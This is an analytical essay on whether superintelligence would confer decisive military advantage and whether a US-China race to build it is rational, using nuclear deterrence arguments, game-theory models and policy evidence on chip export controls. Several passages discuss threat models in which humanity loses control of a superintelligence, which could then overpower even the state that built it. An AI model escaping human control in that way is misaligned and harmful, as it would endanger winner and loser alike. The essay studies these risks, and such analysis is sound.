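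Much of Fearon's argument is that an attacker could not be sure of these odds. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together beforehand. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on guesses about hidden weapons and enemy deception, and nobody could check whether its estimate was accurate. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a perfect strike may be a problem that no computer can solve. Winter-Levy is less sure of that but agrees that the problem is very hard.

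A near-perfect missile shield would remove the need to find an enemy's missiles before launch. It would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit every warhead within half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal as large as Russia's. AI might design cheaper interceptors and better predict a missile's path. The attacker can respond by adding decoys, which often cost less than interceptors, or by using missiles that change course in flight. It can also attack underwater. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles.

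### How much destruction would be too much?

Even a strike that left some weapons intact might change how states behave. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would gain an attacker nothing useful, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. The American government has long pursued damage limitation instead. Supporters of this approach see a vast difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think a state that can limit its losses can make more believable threats.

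On this second view, AI could give the leader more bargaining power well before it could disarm anyone. That would matter a great deal in a crisis over Taiwan, for example, but it falls short of the complete dominance Aschenbrenner describes, because a president would still have to be willing to lose some cities over the dispute.

Leaders may also choose not to use an advantage. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had nuclear weapons several years before the Soviet Union but did not attack it, partly because leaders doubted that the American public would tolerate such a war. The comparison is imperfect because the early American arsenal was small. He adds that American forces had far better technology than their opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

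### Faster research against slower rearmament

A rival's countermeasures help only if they are ready in time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on how quickly AI progress becomes military advantage and how quickly the threatened state adapts. Adaptation has lagged before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy at times tracked Soviet submarines rather well, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

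A leader with about ten months before its rivals caught up could do little with a missile shield that takes years to build. Installing millions of underwater sensors would also take time, and other states would see it happening. But a country could improve its analysis of existing data quickly and secretly, so its rival might not know to add more decoys. A sudden gain in intelligence analysis, perhaps combined with a cyberattack, is therefore the most worrying version of premise 2. The leader would still have to risk its own survival on an untested result.

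If military research sped up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, these delays might shrink, and superintelligence might also invent weapons nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon compares such speculation to Calvinball, the *Calvin and Hobbes* game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything physics allows, including control people's minds, no countermeasure would be safe. But he sees little sense in racing to build such an AI, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with that power.

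He does think some limits would hold for any intelligence. If a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, the enemy's AI can't predict it, however clever it is, because the necessary information doesn't exist outside the room. Greater intelligence therefore can't always replace missing information, and a state can deliberately make information about its weapons hard to get. These limits don't rule out a weapon that nobody has imagined.

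### Inventing AI first or spreading it furthest

A broader objection to premise 2 is that power comes from using a technology throughout an economy more than from inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the United States rose in the late 19th century by spreading machine tools through many industries, although Germany led in newer sectors such as chemicals. Citing related work by Ding and Allan Dafoe, Katzke and Futerman write that other states could probably keep up militarily if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

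In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread roughly as electricity did. Factories gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around electricity, which took decades.

Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, wrote a chapter on the arrival of AGI in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026). Rendall and colleagues cite it alongside Fearon's for the similar point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Fearon's example is an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to change their training and organization. That would take thousands of decisions by people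 who often want different things.

However, superintelligence might be able to redesign a factory, which an electric motor couldn't do. It could plan the new production lines, write the software, train the staff and eventually run the robots. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a version of this worry among middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union. They hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Segal warns that they may never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves but still need enormous amounts of computing power and money.

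This reply is strongest where the work is mostly digital and few people have to agree, as in hacking or analyzing satellite images. It is weaker for a fleet of submarines or a missile shield, which need materials, construction and testing even if the design is perfect. A government could save time by letting AI make the decisions that people now argue over, but it would give up some control over its own forces.

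Every use of AI needs computing power, so spreading it also takes chips. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. Although Ding's argument weakens the claim that the inventor wins, a country with most of the chips could therefore have an advantage in both inventing AI and using it. For the United States and China, nuclear deterrence is the stronger objection to premise 2, since it would protect the slower country even if AI spread very unevenly.

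### When belief in the advantage is enough

States can act on premise 2 whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is or what it can do. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. A government that expected this would have a motive to race, or even to attack the other side's AI projects, even if Fearon's reasoning is sound.

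Sarah Kreps examines the uncertainty behind such fears in her chapter, *Racing Toward Clarity*. She starts with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond. The dilemma gets worse when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She notes that between 1945 and 1962, Washington and Moscow's uncertainty about each other contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because progress is hidden in code, data and private computing centres.

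Kreps concludes that a long, uncertain approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that moving faster might be safer if rivals can watch each other's progress. AGI might then help governments predict how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade. She assumes states and companies can see enough of one another's work through, for example, published test results or estimates of computing power. She also assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, although similar systems may come sooner.

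Miles Brundage, who writes the next chapter, thinks competition itself is the danger because it pushes companies and countries to neglect safety and security. He expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Whether he or Kreps is right depends largely on whether competitors will stay open with one another. Anthropic's redactions in 2026 are evidence against Kreps's assumption that they will. Speed also creates a problem that her argument doesn't solve. It shortens the period of uncertainty, but it leaves a threatened state less time to protect its weapons.

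A frightened state may protect its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. It might let lower-ranking officers authorize a launch, or communicate less with its submarines so that an enemy can't intercept the messages. Both steps make retaliation more certain and accidents more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that beliefs about technological progress also affect how much risk states will take when adding AI to their nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

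These fears are hard to settle because no state can test a first strike. That should deter a cautious attacker, who can't be sure the plan would work, but the defender can't prove that it would fail. Missile defence has already raised fears of this kind. Fearon writes that Russian worries about American missile defences appear to have contributed to weapons such as Poseidon, although those defences could not have stopped a full Russian attack.

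## Is racing the rational choice for a state?

According to premise 4, coming second is intolerable, so the contest is zero-sum. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to test this. It can show what a government would have to believe for racing to be its best choice, though it can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

If a superintelligence that nobody controls would ruin both sides, the contest isn't strictly zero-sum. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a side, losing 0 and a catastrophe −10. The two sides' payoffs sum to 1 if one of them wins safely and to −20 in a catastrophe, so both gain from avoiding it. They might still race, because a side that is cautious on its own may lose to the other.

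### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the dilemma to the think tank's own work in the 1950s. In it, the police have caught two partners in crime, and each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, and both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

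In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it fears that the other will. The table gives one state's payoffs in each game. The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to represent the racers' view. The trust dilemma numbers come from Katzke and Futerman.

| | Both hold back | This state races alone | This state holds back alone | Both race |
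|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. A promise to hold back has little credibility, because each side would gain by breaking it.

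In the trust dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 10 if it also holds back, but only 2 if it races. If the rival races, the state does better by racing too. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither state can do better by changing course alone. Which game two states are playing depends on whether each would rather race alone or have both hold back.

### How competition wears away safety

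*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can speed up by skimping on precautions. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

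A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1 and both teams know that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.5, the follower can win by dropping its safety to just under 0.2. The follower gets nothing if the leader wins, so it will accept an almost 20 per cent chance of success. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the follower could at best tie, even with no precautions. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40 per cent.

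More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. The formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 80 per cent with five if capability can vary by as much as safety can, enmity is 1, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. With two teams and half the enmity, the risk falls to zero.

Information can also increase the danger. In the two-team case with full enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if both teams know exactly how capable each of them is, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This counts against Kreps's argument that a fast race might be safer if rivals can watch each other's progress. However, she was mainly concerned with miscalculation in a crisis, and the model doesn't include crises or wars. It also considers only knowledge of capability, whereas a state could learn whether its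 rival was keeping a promise without learning how capable the rival's AI was.

### The racers' assumptions turned against racing

Armstrong and colleagues assume the danger of a disaster, which Katzke and Futerman try to derive from the racers' own beliefs. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that well-informed states put survival first.

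Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make losing control of a superintelligence both worse and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely it is. An AI able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the state that built it. The sudden leap in capability that such an advantage requires would also leave its builders very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. A race would shorten that time further and draw researchers away from safety. Katzke and Futerman add the risks of war with a rival and of dictatorship at home, and conclude that informed states would rather have nobody build superintelligence than build it themselves.

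In their trust dilemma, a state needs little trust in its rival to hold back. If the rival holds back with probability p, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better when p exceeds 1/9 (about 11 per cent). They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

But their numbers only illustrate the game, and a state that sees less danger in racing needs much more trust in its rival to hold back. Suppose a state wants only to survive and stay independent, and anyone who builds superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If nobody builds it, the state is safe. If the state builds it alone, it is safe 90 per cent of the time. If two equal states race, each is safe 45 per cent of the time, because it has to win and keep control. If the state holds back while its rival builds, it is never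 safe. This is still a trust dilemma, because the state is safer if nobody builds superintelligence than if it builds alone. But it should hold back only if it is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the risk of losing control were 50 per cent, it would need to be only 33 per cent sure.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state would keep racing. The United States is close to building superintelligence. It estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it if it continues, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead if it stops. Leaders who consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will accept the 10 per cent risk. They would stop if they thought extinction was more than about twice as bad as Chinese domination, or if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per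 cent.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that states seek security and don't value dominance for its own sake. A government that greatly valued dominance might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, in which case the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, calculate how severe a catastrophe has to be before a self-interested state would pause. Their paper is a preprint from May and has not been peer reviewed. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

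Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The result depends on four variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic resources.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is the harm a catastrophe does to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
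- Uncertainty (σ) determines how easily the weaker side can win.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses to make its AI safe may still win, and its win carries no such risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of experts. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Using these surveys to estimate the risk from racing requires judgement.

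The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether and when superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in its formulas, so σ measures how much luck matters compared with capability and speed.

The appendix works out when pausing is the better choice. Let s be a racer's safety level, which is 0.85, and let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The boost from racing is B = (1 − s)/σ, and exp(B) is the factor by which a lone racer multiplies its odds of winning. A state should pause in these two cases:

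- The rival pauses, and C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × Q − 1.
- The rival races, and C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × Q − 1.

For example, if two equal states compete in a winner-takes-all contest, and a state that races alone wins 90 per cent of the time, then W is 1, Q is 0.5 and exp(B) is 9.

Suppose the rival pauses. If this state pauses too, it has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win and no risk of catastrophe, which is worth 0.5. If it races, it has a 76.5 per cent chance of a safe win (85 per cent of 90 per cent) and a 13.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is therefore worth 0.765 − 0.135C, which is more than 0.5 if C is below about 2.

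Now suppose the rival races. If this state pauses, it has a 10 per cent chance of a safe win, and the chance of catastrophe is 13.5 per cent. If it races, those chances are 42.5 per cent and 15 per cent. Pausing would lower its chance of a safe win by 32.5 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by only 1.5 points, so pausing is worthwhile only if C is above about 22.

The table gives one state's payoff for three values of C.

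| C | Both pause | This state races alone | This state pauses alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma: racing dominates |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.59 | −1.25 | −1.08 | Trust dilemma |
| 30 | 0.50 | −3.29 | −3.95 | −4.08 | Pausing dominates |

When C is 2, the drop in value from losing the race to a catastrophe is twice the drop from winning to losing. A government could value the outcomes this way even if it cared only about its own country, which would be among the victims.

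When C is between 2 and 22, a state's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to pause, and the trust it needs to justify pausing falls quickly as C rises. The state should pause only if it is at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will pause when C is 3, or at least 14 per cent sure when C is 10.

### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible situations, which they call "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The next table uses the same formulas to extend the illustration to unequal states. The odds in the first column are the leader's and the follower's chances of winning when both make the same choice.

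| Odds | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | C below 2.0 | 2.0 to 21.7 | None | Above 21.7 |
| 70 to 30 | C below 3.1 | 3.1 to 12.6 | None | Above 12.6 |
| 95 to 5 | C below 1.3 | None | 1.3 to 4.6 | Above 4.6 |

Subversion complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to build a two-year lead and use part of it for safety work. With odds of 95 to 5 in the leader's favour, it is rational for the leader to pause once C is above 1.3, much as he hopes. But if C is below 4.6, the follower then races, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 5 to 32 per cent. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

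Luck changes the results considerably. Racing is less effective under Roussel and colleagues' own settings than in the illustration. With σ at 0.1, a lone racer from a level start wins 82 per cent of the time, and the two thresholds for equal states fall from about 2 and 22 to 1.6 and 8.9. With σ at 0.2, a lone racer wins only 68 per cent of the time, and the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize also lowers the thresholds, to 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7 and σ is 0.1.

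The assumption that a pause removes all danger favors pausing. If an AI built after a pause still had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the thresholds in the illustration would rise from about 2 and 22 to about 3 and 33. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, it would only postpone the danger.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Real states choose repeatedly as the technology develops, and a state that loses may later build its own superintelligence, perhaps less carefully. More countries may join the race, which would probably make a pause harder to sustain. A president facing an election in four years may weigh the risks differently from the country as a whole. And a government could keep developing AI while spending more on safety, which the model doesn't allow.

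### Would holding back change what the rival does?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain complete dominance.

They argue that the danger goes beyond AI with the wrong goals. Somebody could use obedient AI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, or a series of smaller disruptions could bring society down. People could also gradually hand over power to AI systems, because anyone who refused would fall behind competitors. Even solving alignment perfectly would not remove these dangers. Dealing with them takes laws, negotiations and public debate, which are hard to speed up.

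They also think racing undermines the safety research meant to make racing acceptable. Much of that research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and a warning is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With the changed numbers, a state gets 3 whether it races alone or both states hold back. But if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing therefore never does worse than holding back, and a state with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back would race. Their case therefore also depends on the claims that cooperation brings extra benefits and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

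In the tables, the rival's choice does not depend on this state's, so the second claim changes the game. Racing is dominant in the illustration with a C of 1. But if the rival sees this state's choice before making its own, and is certain to race if this state does, pausing is the better choice when it leads the rival to pause at least 58 per cent of the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a state that starts early may convince its rival that restraint is impossible. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, which they consider unrealistic.

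### A danger that winner and loser share

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of racing into three: the state that starts the race may be overtaken, it may provoke a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. Losing control is different because it would harm both the winner and the loser.

The race is not strictly zero-sum, because no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence. Even hostile states therefore have a reason to share methods that make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

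They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on safety. The plan assumes that Washington would do so, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. It also assumes that China would let the United States finish first.

Leonard Dung is an author of this paper, of *Against racing to AGI* and of the preprint by Roussel and colleagues. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

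### Why a state might race anyway

Supporters of racing can accept nearly all of these models and still reject restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, quotes a version of their case by Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." He argues that it would be too late for the loser to retaliate by building its own AI. If he is right, a country that trusts a rival that turns out to be racing could lose with no chance to recover. In both games, however, this gives a state reason to race only if its rival is racing, and in the trust dilemma it would still prefer mutual restraint.

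States fear being beaten most when the race is close, and Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners also peaks then. In the illustration, a moderate lead is slightly more dangerous than equality, since a follower with a 30 per cent chance has more to gain from racing than one with a 50 per cent chance. But racers are right that two nearly equal states can easily end up in a race neither wants. If the United States and China are only months apart, neither has a large enough lead to pause safely on its own.

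States gain economic and military benefits from AI before anyone reaches superintelligence, which makes pausing less attractive because a government that stops gives those up too. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon include these interim returns in a model for RAND, along with beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. Another RAND author, Root (2026), finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

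Some supporters of racing doubt that a pause would make AI much safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that they argue researchers learn to align powerful AI mainly by studying it, and might soon use it to do the research, so slowing the whole field would also slow safety work. This is plausible for technical research, but less so for an agreement between governments, which they have to make themselves however good the models are.

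A government may also believe that the risk of catastrophe is small. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, and a lone racer still won 90 per cent of the time, C would have to reach about 8 before a state should pause when its rival pauses. With a 1 per cent risk, C would have to reach about 43. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of 15, so two well-informed governments could use the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

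Others may consider defeat as bad as extinction, which makes C equal to 0. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this view to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. A ruler who expects to lose power, and perhaps his life, if a rival wins might feel this way even if most citizens would rather live under foreign domination than die.

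Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of C are rising. They cite warnings by leading researchers, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. This is weak evidence about what leaders would do in a race, because a government can sign a declaration or open a safety institute without giving up much. The official steps the paper lists also date from 2023 and 2024. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates relations between states.

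One confident government could be enough to start a race. Suppose the states in the illustration disagree, with one putting C at 1 and the other at 10. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would much prefer a mutual pause, but it can see that its rival will race, and it would do better by racing than by pausing alone. Both then race, even though the second believes a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good.

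## Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

Premise 3 is the empirical claim that rival states know what superintelligence would mean, or soon will, and will try to build it first. In such a race, governments would aim for AI far beyond human ability and commit large resources to getting it before anyone else. Countries can also compete fiercely over AI without seeking superintelligence, since they may want a bigger software industry, better drones or more productive factories.

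American officials often say they are in an AI race. Chinese officials say much less about superintelligence. Each government's spending, building and sales are usually better evidence than its statements.

### How the race entered American policy

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024, the commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. MeriTalk reported that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The commission wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the project to have a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders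 first.

The U.S.-China commission's proposal would have relied on private companies, unlike the original Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the government would have to work through contracts with these companies. He thought the United States had to move first because everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI.

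That doesn't show that Beijing had an AGI programme of its own. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission described the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one critical technology to another. The commission was judging technology in general, and critics called the evidence for an AGI race threadbare.

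The commission's priorities changed in 2025, when its first recommendation was a single agency for "economic statecraft" that would combine the offices that run export controls and sanctions. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes another proposal, a large programme to keep the United States ahead in quantum technology. The commission still thought the leader in quantum technology and AI would gain great power, including control over the encryption of the digital economy.

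The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". The "stack" is everything AI needs, from chips to finished models. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the commission found China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. The commission also found that Chinese chipmakers still lagged behind and that the United States had far more computing power, mainly because of export restrictions. The commission's focus had shifted from building AGI to preventing China from getting chips.

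The Trump administration calls its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and says it wants "global AI dominance". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that speed wins and that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. But the budget did not match the strategy, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

Official language is also a poor guide to what the administration wants to build. Since September 2026, the administration has used "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) even calls chips "super intelligence (SI) chips". A promise to lead in "super intelligence" may therefore mean only that American companies should sell the most chips and software.

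Most American investment in AI comes from companies. Segal reports that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Private investment was about 33 times as large, though the figures cover different periods and leave out military research. Many leaders of frontier labs expect models to keep improving predictably as they add computing power and data, which Segal says could bring superintelligence in three to five years. The labs may therefore be racing to superintelligence even if the government mainly wants them to beat Chinese competitors.

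### Withholding chips and selling them

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. A state that believed premise 2 would have a strong reason to do this, since automated research runs on chips.

But Washington has repeatedly loosened the restrictions. It has allowed Nvidia to ship the H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently tried to race. If officials expected these chips to decide who dominates the world, it would be hard to explain why they let a rival buy them.

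Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes the views of people who support the sales, such as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. They regard AI that improves AI as another step in normal development. They argue that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner, and that sales would keep it dependent on American ones. Anthropic and many China hawks disagree, and think the United States has only a limited time to use its advantage in computing power.

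Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China, such as those in Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres also need permission before they start renting out more than that amount to such a company from chips they already have.

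The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The licence requirement exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which suggests that officials worry more about advanced AI than about Chinese use of American chips in general.

Officials disagreed about how strict to be. The bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, but its announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule. Rhodium Group also relays reports that Commerce had paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Commerce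 put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist only in late November.

The table shows Rhodium Group's estimates of how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese firms under two US policy scenarios. In the looser scenario, Washington closes the smuggling routes but lets Chinese firms rent chips from big American cloud companies. In the stricter one, it blocks remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

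| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Stricter controls would more than triple the American advantage in 2030 if Chinese production grew slowly, but would increase it by only two-thirds if production grew quickly. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome falls somewhere between them.

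Even strict controls would not prove that the United States was racing, because some supporters of such controls want it to slow its own frontier development and think it can safely do so only if China slows down too.

### What China says, funds and builds

China announced in 2017 that it wanted to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that almost every congressional briefing on Chinese AI mentions this goal. But a country could lead in AI without having superintelligence, and the targets in China's later plans are mostly for how widely AI is used. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 call for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The guidelines cover science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government.

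Two witnesses at a House committee hearing in April 2026 described China's aims differently. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a powerful tool, not to achieve AGI. He described an effort that covered chips, data centres, models and applications. Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute called China a "fast-following adversary" that hopes to overtake the United States by 2030. He thought China lacked the capital, talent and chips to do so fairly, so it resorted to theft.

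The two accounts are partly compatible. A government can want to overtake the United States in AI, and steal to do it, without believing that the first superintelligence will be decisive. Mahmood's case is stronger on chips than on talent. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a critic of Beijing, says China has some of the world's best AI engineers but can't make frontier chips at the scale it wants. Segal adds that China trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, although the United States attracts the most talented.

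Some Chinese companies say they want superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as only a starting point. He announced a three-stage roadmap to artificial superintelligence, in which AI would learn from people, then act on their behalf, then improve itself and surpass them. Alibaba was already planning to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal.

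Such announcements are evidence about companies, which also want to sell cloud services and recruit researchers. Whether they are also evidence about the state depends on how closely it works with those companies. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which Segal says speeds the flow of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. The state can also overrule its biggest companies. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before it was due, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion.

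The Chinese government also invests in the industry. The Wire China reported in 2026 that the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was finalizing talks to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A stake could give officials more influence over DeepSeek, or it could be ordinary industrial policy. It isn't strong evidence of a race to superintelligence, especially since the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other American labs.

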